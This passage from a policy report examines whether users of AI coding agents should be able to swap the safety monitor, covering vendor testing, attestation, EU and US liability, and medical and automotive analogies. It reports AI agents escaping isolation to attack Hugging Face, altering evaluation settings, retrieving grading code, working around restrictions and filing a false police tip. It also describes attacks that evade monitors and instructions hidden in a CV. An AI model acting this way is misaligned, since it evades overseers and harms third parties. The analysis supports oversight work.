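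These figures show that people avoid prompts, but none comes from users who replaced one monitor with another, so they don't show that people would pick a bad monitor. Some users want more oversight than they have. Before Claude Code had a monitor, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, began building one. It sent each pending action to a small model, approved the 90% that were routine and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. He shelved it when Anthropic's monitor arrived, so having a monitor seems to have mattered more to him than using his own. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set Claude Code's monitor not to approve actions that send messages to other people.

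Anthropic chose these customers for its stories, so they show that careful users exist but not how common they are. Its broader usage data suggests that Claude Code users are careful when a decision seems important, since they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users rarely choose a monitor, so they may give that choice more thought than a routine permission request. But even a careful user will notice a monitor's false alarms more readily than its misses.

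### What a vendor can see and change

A model's maker can read data that outsiders usually can't, including the agent's hidden reasoning and the internal activity behind its text. Either may reveal an intention that the agent's commands don't. Anthropic already runs one check on its servers that users can't easily reproduce. When Claude reads a web page, a file or the output of a tool, a probe looks for attempts to hijack the agent and, if it finds one, adds a warning to what the agent sees. Users presumably keep this check if they replace only the monitor and the agent still runs on Anthropic's servers, but they lose it if they move the agent to a laptop.

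Vendors' privileged access matters less for the monitors that approve commands. The monitors in Codex and Claude Code don't read the agent's hidden reasoning, so users who replace them don't lose that evidence. A user who runs an open-weight agent can also read its reasoning and internal activity. Privileged access is therefore a good reason for vendors to monitor their own agents on their own servers, but a weaker reason to stop users from choosing the monitor that reviews commands.

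A vendor can also do much more testing than one user can. Cursor's team started with about 12 hours of its developers' sessions, reduced them to 6,122 labelled rows, and wrote synthetic cases for dangers too rare to appear in the sessions. The team ran the same cases repeatedly to find any that the monitor sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked, usually because the policy was unclear. When the team changed the policy's categories, it relabelled or rebuilt the test set. Few individual developers would do any of this for a monitor on one laptop.

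When testing reveals a weakness, the vendor can fix it for everyone at once. After Apollo Research found attacks that got past Claude Code's monitor, Anthropic strengthened the monitor for its users. A developer who had installed a local model as the monitor might get the improvements to the harness but not any changes to Anthropic's model.

But each update also replaces the monitor with one the user didn't choose. Anthropic's stronger monitor caught more of Apollo's attacks overall but missed a few that the old one had caught. Most users would benefit from that change, but a company that happens to face those few attacks would be worse off. A faulty update would also reach every user at once, whereas different monitors would be less likely to fail together.

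### When the vendor's own oversight fails

A company that monitors its own agent is judging its own product, and it has commercial reasons to be lenient. Anthropic advertises that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and each unnecessary block reduces that benefit. The company also has a reason to be strict, because a serious accident would damage its reputation. Still, two incidents in 2026 showed that leading AI companies can fail to control their own agents.

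In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

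In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

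These incidents show that vendors' oversight can fail, but we can't infer from them how often it fails or whether customers would have done better. They happened in evaluations and internal use, where safeguards may differ from those in products. A monitor chosen by someone else might also have failed, especially in July, when the agents were faking their tool calls.

Vendors can also point to successes. Inside Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do, which is what the developer with the failing script would want. In another session, the monitor flagged commands that would have killed processes across roughly two thousand computing units and ended training jobs in progress. However, Anthropic chose which successes to publish, and nobody can list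 the misses that went unnoticed.

Both kinds of case support having someone outside the company check its monitoring, which doesn't require the customer to run the monitor. Apollo kept some of its attacks from Anthropic, so it could test a vendor-held monitor independently. Cursor is independent in a different way, because it works with models from many companies and chose its monitor after trying a wide range of them. It is still judging its own product, but it has less reason to favour a particular developer's model.

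### Private data, lost connections and cost

Some users can't send their work to a vendor's monitor, or can do so only under certain conditions. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, lets a hospital share patient data with a company that processes it for the hospital, but only under a contract that limits what the company may do with the data. European data-protection law also requires a contract with outside companies that process personal data for an organization. These rules allow vendor-held monitoring but make it slower and more expensive to arrange, and some vendors may not offer a suitable contract.

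The privacy argument for a local monitor depends on where the agent runs. It is quite weak if a hospital's agent already uses Claude on Anthropic's servers, because sending the transcript to an Anthropic monitor on the same service gives the company little new information. The argument is strong when the agent runs entirely inside the hospital, since a remote monitor might then be the only reason patient data leaves the building.

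Even then, keeping the data on the user's machine doesn't require letting the user choose the model. A vendor could test one monitor and ship it for local use with its policy and threshold. The monitor would then also work offline. But the vendor could no longer fix it immediately, and anyone with the model's weights could practise attacks on a private copy. Makers of strong commercial models would probably also be reluctant to release the weights.

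An agent can lose its monitor even when the internet connection works. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. If an agent from another supplier had relied on Claude as its only monitor, a harness that fails closed would have stopped every action that needed review. A second approved monitor would have kept the agent working, as it would during an ordinary outage or when a cloud provider doesn't offer the vendor's monitor.

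Cost is a weaker argument for replacing the monitor than it was, because Anthropic no longer charges individual and team subscribers for the monitor's overhead. A less capable model also isn't always cheaper to run. When Cursor's team tried models with less reasoning, a model that had trouble interpreting the policy could use more time and tokens to produce a worse answer. They chose a small model with enough reasoning to reach a clear decision. For a developer who wants to save money, cost per verdict is therefore a better measure than price per token alone.

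### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, treated Anthropic's influence over its own models as a security risk, which goes much further than replacing a monitor. The department wanted its AI contracts to allow any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

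A department memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made the department doubt that the software would keep working.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Judge Rita Lin also rejected the government's technical case. Neither side disputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model after the department has deployed it. Changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old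 one, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that this law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the point about deployed models, it noted that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the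 law targets intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

The two rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The law in the California case concerns what an "adversary" may do, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that narrower definition. But the courts clearly disagree about retaliation. Lin concluded that the government was punishing criticism, while the appeals court concluded that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

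Commentators who took part in the litigation also disagree. CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling creates uncertainty for technology companies that work with the military. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, the customer in this dispute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

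On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

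The dispute was about contract terms and model training, and nobody in it asked to replace a monitor. The version of Claude for national-security customers had a monitor, but it could only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. A monitor that can deny actions gives its supplier much more direct control. If its harness fails closed, it can also cause the kind of unexpected shutdown that worried the appeals court. A military customer would therefore presumably object even more strongly to a vendor-held monitor in its agents.

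Changing suppliers doesn't remove this kind of influence, because the new supplier also trains its model. Testing each new version before use, as the department already did with Claude, addresses the risk more directly. The dispute shows that some customers will reject a safeguard they don't control, however good its test results are. But one dispute between a company and an unusually powerful customer can't show how often suppliers abuse their position, and Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

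### Approved lists, administrators and added monitors

A maker can let users choose a monitor from an approved list, which includes only models that pass tests in the maker's own harness. Cursor's test system shows this is practical, because it runs cases through the same software as the live product, can substitute a different model, and detects replies that the software can't parse. The maker can promise all users no more than the worst model on the list achieves, but it could also publish a separate figure for each model.

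Keeping the list of approved monitors up to date takes work, because a monitor's recall also depends on the agent it watches. Five monitors and four agents make 20 combinations to test, and each new agent adds five more. The maker may also be tempted to list only its own models and call the others unsafe. Users could trust the list more if an outside group ran the tests or the maker published its pass mark.

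Giving an administrator control of the monitor can help when the employees it interrupts could otherwise change it. Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An administrator can stop frustrated employees from weakening the monitor, and has more reason than any one employee to pay for proper testing. But the administrator may also want to spend less, and someone working alone is both administrator and user. Controlling the monitor's model also achieves little if employees can still edit its policy. At Garner, teams working on core intellectual property learned to make the monitor's instructions more or less permissive.

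A third option lets users tighten the monitoring but not loosen it. The original monitor keeps running and the user's monitor can only add denials, so recall can't fall below the original's. Some customers already do something similar with other safeguards. Gusto sends its agents' calls to outside tools through a proxy that inspects prompts and restricts the tools before Claude Code's monitor checks the action. Engineers at Nuro use their settings to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletions. This option doesn't help someone who works offline, because it still needs the original monitor.

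### Proving which model ran

An approved list is useful only if the maker can tell which model a user has installed. A file name or a label in a log isn't enough, because a gateway can send requests to a different model under the same name. Remote attestation, which lets one computer prove to another what software it has loaded, could be used to verify the monitor.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in a chip and certifies the matching public key. Other software on the machine can ask the chip for a signature but can't read the secret key.
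2. As the machine starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. The last program in the chain hashes the monitor's weights, policy and threshold.
3. The chip combines each new hash $m$ with the value already in a protected register, $R$, using a hash function $H$:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m).$$

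The bars mean that the chip joins the two values end to end. Software can add to this record but can't set the register to an arbitrary value, so a program can't hide what loaded before it.

4. The verifier, which might be the maker's server, sends a new random number. The chip signs this number, the register's value and a public key that the monitor's software has just created. The random number prevents someone from reusing an old report.
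5. The verifier checks the chip's certificate and signature, and compares the register with the value that an approved monitor would produce.
6. If they match, the verifier accepts only verdicts signed with the private key that belongs to the public key in the report.

Without the last step, a company could attest a machine that holds the approved model and then get its verdicts from a cheaper model elsewhere. The hash also distinguishes a compressed model from the original, so a four-bit copy of an approved monitor will fail the check. It should fail, because compression can change verdicts near the threshold. For the copy to pass, the maker would have to test it and list it separately.

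The verifier must also be able to withhold something when the check fails. If the harness on the developer's laptop does the checking, the developer can edit the harness to skip it. A vendor that serves the agent from its own computers can enforce the check by refusing to serve the agent until the monitor passes, but it can't do this for an open-weight agent that runs locally. Attestation may also miss an attacker who takes over the monitor's software while it is running, because it records what the machine loaded.

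Customers could use the same method to check their vendor. A company that had tested one version of a vendor-held monitor could require proof that the same version was still running, and test again when the hash changed. In the Pentagon's case, this could have guarded against a secret change during an operation. But it wouldn't have addressed the appeals court's point that Anthropic shapes each new version.

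NVIDIA (2026) addresses a related problem with its Open Agent Safety Platform, a design for data-centre servers announced on 28 September. The agent runs on the server's main processor inside OpenShell, an open-source sandbox. A watchdog called Sentry runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4, which sits on the server's only path to the AI model. Sentry records the agent's interactions, policy decisions and tool use, and can enforce policy as traffic passes. An agent that took over the main processor would therefore still have to get past Sentry. NVIDIA sells both processors, so it has an interest in the argument that safety needs separate hardware.

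An operator could presumably use this position to restrict agents to an approved set of models. But controlling where a request goes doesn't prove which model answers it, so the operator would still need attestation from the machine at the other end. Whoever owns the server presumably also sets the watchdog's policy. The design can protect a company from its agents, but it gives a vendor less assurance about what the company has installed. It doesn't help the developer with a laptop unless the agent moves to such a server.

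Attestation can show which model ran, but not whether it judges well. The chip will sign a valid report even for a model that approves everything. The report becomes useful when its hash matches a model that somebody has tested with the same policy, threshold and transcript format. The maker can then say that the tested monitor reviewed the upload, but how well the tests predict whether it was likely to stop the upload depends on how closely the test cases resembled the developer's work.

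## Who answers for a replaced safety part

A signed record of which model reviewed an action also helps settle who is responsible if the action does harm. In the EU, the AI Act determines who has to show that a system meets safety requirements, and product-liability law determines who pays for certain kinds of damage. In the United States, most claims for such damage fall under state law, though members of Congress have proposed federal rules.

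### A hiring agent under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The deployer, who uses the system at work, has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. An agent that debugs scripts isn't normally high-risk, but software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates normally is.

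Suppose an employer buys an agent that ranks applicants and writes to those it rejects. Before a letter goes out, a monitor checks the reasons for the rejection, blocks any rejection based on age or nationality, and refers doubtful cases to a recruiter. The employer then replaces this monitor with a cheap local model.

The rules probably still apply to the agent and the new monitor even though they come from different companies. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines cover linked and agentic systems whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose.

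Two of the Act's requirements affect the swap. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, resisting over-reliance on it, and overriding or stopping it. A monitor can't satisfy this article by itself because it isn't a person. But human oversight still depends on the monitor, since the recruiter sees only the cases it refers. If the new model approves nearly all of the agent's decisions, the recruiter still has the authority to stop a bad rejection but never learns of it.

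Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider has to state the accuracy in the instructions. A weaker monitor lets more improper rejections through, so the accuracy figure in the vendor's instructions may no longer be true. The system must also resist inputs designed to make it fail. For example, an applicant can hide an instruction in white text in a CV, and the new monitor may follow it even if the old one didn't.

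#### When the employer becomes the provider

The employer takes over the provider's duties if the swap is a "substantial modification". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, a law firm's copy of the Act's definitions, defines this as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The definition gives roughly these results for the hiring agent.

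| What happens to the monitor | Did the assessment cover it? | Does compliance suffer? | Who is the provider afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer picks another model that the vendor assessed | Yes | No, if the assessment was sound | The vendor |
| The employer installs an unassessed model that is as good | No | No | The vendor |
| The employer installs an unassessed, weaker model | No | Probably | The employer |
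| The vendor itself installs an unassessed, weaker model | No | Probably | The vendor, which must assess the system again |

The employer can't tell whether the second or third row applies without testing the new model, so an employer who skips the test may have become a provider without knowing it.

The answer is less clear when the product has a setting that accepts any model name. The vendor obviously foresaw that customers would use the setting, but the definition refers to what was foreseen in the assessment. An assessment that covers every model has to cover one that approves everything, so the system would have to meet the requirements through its fixed rules and human reviewers alone. A vendor that can't show that it does would do better to assess a list of approved models and say that it hasn't assessed any others.

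Official guidance may settle the point. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and supply-chain responsibilities. Lawyers already see the risk for customers. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, quotes a comment on the draft classification guidelines about "other actors" who "assume provider responsibilities through modification or rebranding".

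An employer that becomes the provider needs technical documentation, a quality-management system and a new conformity assessment. Providers of hiring systems carry out this assessment themselves, so the employer would be certifying its own choice of monitor.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, in the official text as of July 2026, the vendor stops being the provider of that specific system but must still help the new provider. It must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The vendor is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. That exemption suits the maker of a general-purpose agent that a customer adapts for recruitment, but not a vendor that sold its product for hiring.

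The employer may get less help from the new monitor's maker. Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, but it exempts components released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A small guard model that can only classify probably isn't general-purpose. The employer could therefore have to give the authorities evidence about an open-source monitor whose maker isn't required to help.

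None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, which include hiring agents, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the US law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Systems already on the market before those dates mostly stay outside the requirements until someone changes their design significantly, so replacing the monitor in 2028 could bring an older hiring agent under the Act. Meanwhile, the employer must still obey discrimination and data-protection law.

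### Paying for the damage in Europe

The AI Act provides no compensation, but the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't negligent. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely economic loss are not enough. The rejected applicant would therefore have to sue the employer under equality law, and a company whose source code ends up on a paste site couldn't claim under the Directive either. The Directive is much better suited to a home user whose agent deletes the family photographs after a monitor the user chose approved the command.

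The agent and the monitor are both software, which matters for that user. According to a recital reproduced by Lexaris, a legal-monitoring service, software is a product however its maker supplies it, and it can be a component of another product. Product Law Perspective (2026) lists among the liable parties the maker of the product, the maker of a component whose defect made the product defective, and parties that materially alter a product before resale.

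The maker of the agent answers for a component within its control, meaning one that the maker adds, or authorises or consents to someone else adding. Under the recitals, a maker doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands, so offering a setting that accepts any model name is probably not consent. A maker that tests a list of monitors and presents them as part of its product comes much closer to consenting, so it is more likely to be responsible for a replacement monitor than a maker that accepts any model without testing it would be.

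Courts also have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product and what they will connect to it. The user of a carelessly made agent could argue that it was defective on the day of purchase, because it accepted a monitor that approves everything and gave no warning. The maker would reply that the user chose the monitor, and a court can reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. It is hard to predict how a court would weigh these arguments.

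Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. DataGuidance, a regulatory research service, notes that the same principles apply when the modification is a software update. A reseller that installs a cheaper monitor would therefore be liable as the manufacturer, unless it can show that the defect was in a part it hadn't modified. A user who makes the same swap at home doesn't become a manufacturer, because they don't supply the product to anyone else. There may also be no one to sue for the monitor itself, because the Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

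According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Product Law Perspective explains that older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification brings them under the new ones.

The date doesn't have the same effect everywhere, because a directive works through national laws. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for passing them. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company, so the old national law still governs the claim. A maker that sells across Europe has to check the law in each country.

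### What American law says about removed guards

American courts have dealt with altered safety parts for decades, mostly on machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in a moulding machine's safety gate, and a worker's hand was caught in the machine. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable, because the machine had been safe when it was sold. *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) concerned a forklift with a detachable overhead guard, and the same court let the claim proceed because the manufacturer might have designed the forklift to be used without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court added that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard even when it isn't liable for the design.

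A setting that lets users replace the monitor is more like the detachable guard than the hole in the gate. If other courts followed the New York reasoning, a maker that offers this setting couldn't simply blame the user for changing it, and would be wise to warn users about weak monitors. But these cases come from one state, and courts are still deciding when software counts as a product.

Three members of Congress released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, a proposed federal law, on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent leaked a stranger's data, the stranger could then hold the agent's developer liable, because the agent took the action and the monitor only failed to stop it.

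Replacing the monitor complicates the developer's liability to a stranger harmed by the agent. The developer could argue that it never intended the agent to run without the original monitor, but the stranger had no say in which monitor the user installed. It would be odd if a user could cancel a stranger's claim by changing a setting, but it would be harsh to hold the developer fully liable for a safeguard somebody else removed. The final wording would have to address both concerns.

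The draft is not law, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would also let states add their own rules. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her congressional office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The proposal concerns frontier models, so it would probably not cover the maker of a small guard model.

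Other proposals address modification more directly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a summary of a separate bill, includes in "developer" a person who substantially modifies a product for their own use, which could cover a user who swaps the monitor. A model state bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would keep the frontier developer liable unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. It would also void contracts that shift the developer's liability to other businesses. Under this bill, the developer would remain liable after a foreseeable swap, whatever its terms of service said.

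### Interchangeable parts for insulin dosing

Medical regulators have already written rules for safety-critical parts that users can mix. Some people with diabetes wear a glucose sensor, an insulin pump, and a controller that reads the sensor and adjusts the dose, and the three may come from different companies. In 2018 and 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a device category for each, with its own requirements. A new sensor that meets the sensor requirements can be used in the system without a clinical trial of every combination.

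The sensor's requirements are numerical. Testers compare its readings with blood-glucose measurements taken at the same time and calculate what share of the readings falls within set margins of the true value. The table gives the minimum shares, with margins in mg/dL for readings below 70 mg/dL and as percentages of the true value for all other readings.

| Sensor reading | Within 15 | Within 40 |
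|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 70% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% | 99% |

Over the whole range, 87% of readings must also fall within 20% of the true value. The measured share has to exceed these minimums by enough to give 95% confidence that the sensor meets them. With 1,000 independent pairs of measurements, about 89% would have to fall within 20%. The sensor may never read below 70 when the blood value is above 180, or above 180 when the blood value is below 70, because a controller that acted on such a reading could badly harm the wearer.

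The pump's requirements are mostly about its connections. Its maker needs a procedure for sharing the interface specification with makers of other devices and for checking that they have implemented it correctly. The pump must authenticate the controller, report its own condition, and keep working safely when it receives values outside the specified limits or loses the connection. The controller's maker has to specify what standards a sensor and pump must meet before the controller will work with them, and how it will make sure they meet them.

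In an agent product, the harness is like the pump because it carries out decisions that a replaceable part makes. Several coding agents already meet the equivalent of the lost-connection rule by denying actions when the monitor is unreachable. The FDA's approach would also require a published transcript format, a maximum length and a time limit, so that monitor makers could test against them.

The performance requirement would set a minimum recall for each kind of danger, such as deletions, leaks and actions without consent, with enough test cases for 95% confidence. If recall were averaged across all of them, a monitor that is excellent at catching deletions could pass despite often missing actions without consent. A short list would also name commands that no approved monitor may ever allow, although a fixed rule in the harness would usually be a better way to block them.

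The pump also shows why interface rules aren't enough. It can reject an impossible dose, but it can't distinguish a plausible wrong dose from a correct one, so the FDA also asks for clinical evidence about the controller. Similarly, a harness can't detect when a monitor's readable "allow" is mistaken.

### Car parts without a car

Carmakers face the opposite problem, because their suppliers often design a part before knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". A supplier of a brake-control chip would work roughly as follows.

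1. It assumes what a typical car will require of the chip and what the car will provide in return, such as a separate timer that restarts the chip if it freezes.
2. It designs and tests the chip against those assumptions, and writes them down for the buyer.
3. The carmaker, as integrator, checks each assumption against the actual car.
4. If an assumption is false, the carmaker changes the car, the supplier changes the chip, or one of them shows that the difference doesn't endanger anyone.

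This is an industrial version of an assume-guarantee contract. For the hiring agent, the local monitor's maker might state that it tested the model on English transcripts of up to 8,000 tokens, with one policy per call, in a harness that denies any action without a verdict. If the employer receives applications in German and its transcripts run to 15,000 tokens, the assumptions about language and length fail. The employer then has to shorten and translate the material, find another model, or test this one on German transcripts of that length.

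The procedure gives the employer a useful list of things to check and would catch many careless swaps, but it relies on a competent integrator. A carmaker has safety engineers who can do this work and a legal department that insists on it, whereas the integrator of a replaced monitor may be one person who wanted to save money.

ISO 26262 also deals with malfunctions, but a monitor can receive the transcript, run correctly and still misjudge consent. The car industry's companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard, such as a camera that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Under it, engineers test known dangerous situations and search for ones nobody has thought of yet. This approach is closer to what is needed for a monitor, but it is much harder to complete.

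### Measuring a monitor like a glucose sensor

Testers can check a glucose sensor's reading against a laboratory analysis of drawn blood. They have to check a monitor against human judgments, such as whether a recruiter's message allowed the agent to reject everyone without a degree, and people disagree about these. When OpenAI's researchers examined their monitor's apparent misses, they often agreed with the monitor.

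The sensor's task is also narrower. It estimates one quantity, and a trial can cover most of the range wearers will experience. Some drugs disturb the readings, as paracetamol did with certain older sensors, but testers can look for such substances and makers can list them in the instructions. Nobody can list all the ways to make an upload look harmless.

People can adapt to an AI monitor, whereas blood glucose doesn't adapt to the sensor that measures it. For example, job applicants can share a hidden phrase that gets a CV past a particular monitor, and the monitor's test results become less relevant as more applicants copy it. A glucose sensor's accuracy figures would also still hold with a different pump, but a monitor's recall may change when it monitors a different agent.

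An approval scheme for monitors could use the FDA's interface rules almost unchanged, but the performance rules would have to change more. Each approval would have to name the agent and the kind of work used in the tests, and lapse when either changes. Testers would also need to keep some of their attacks secret and replace them regularly.
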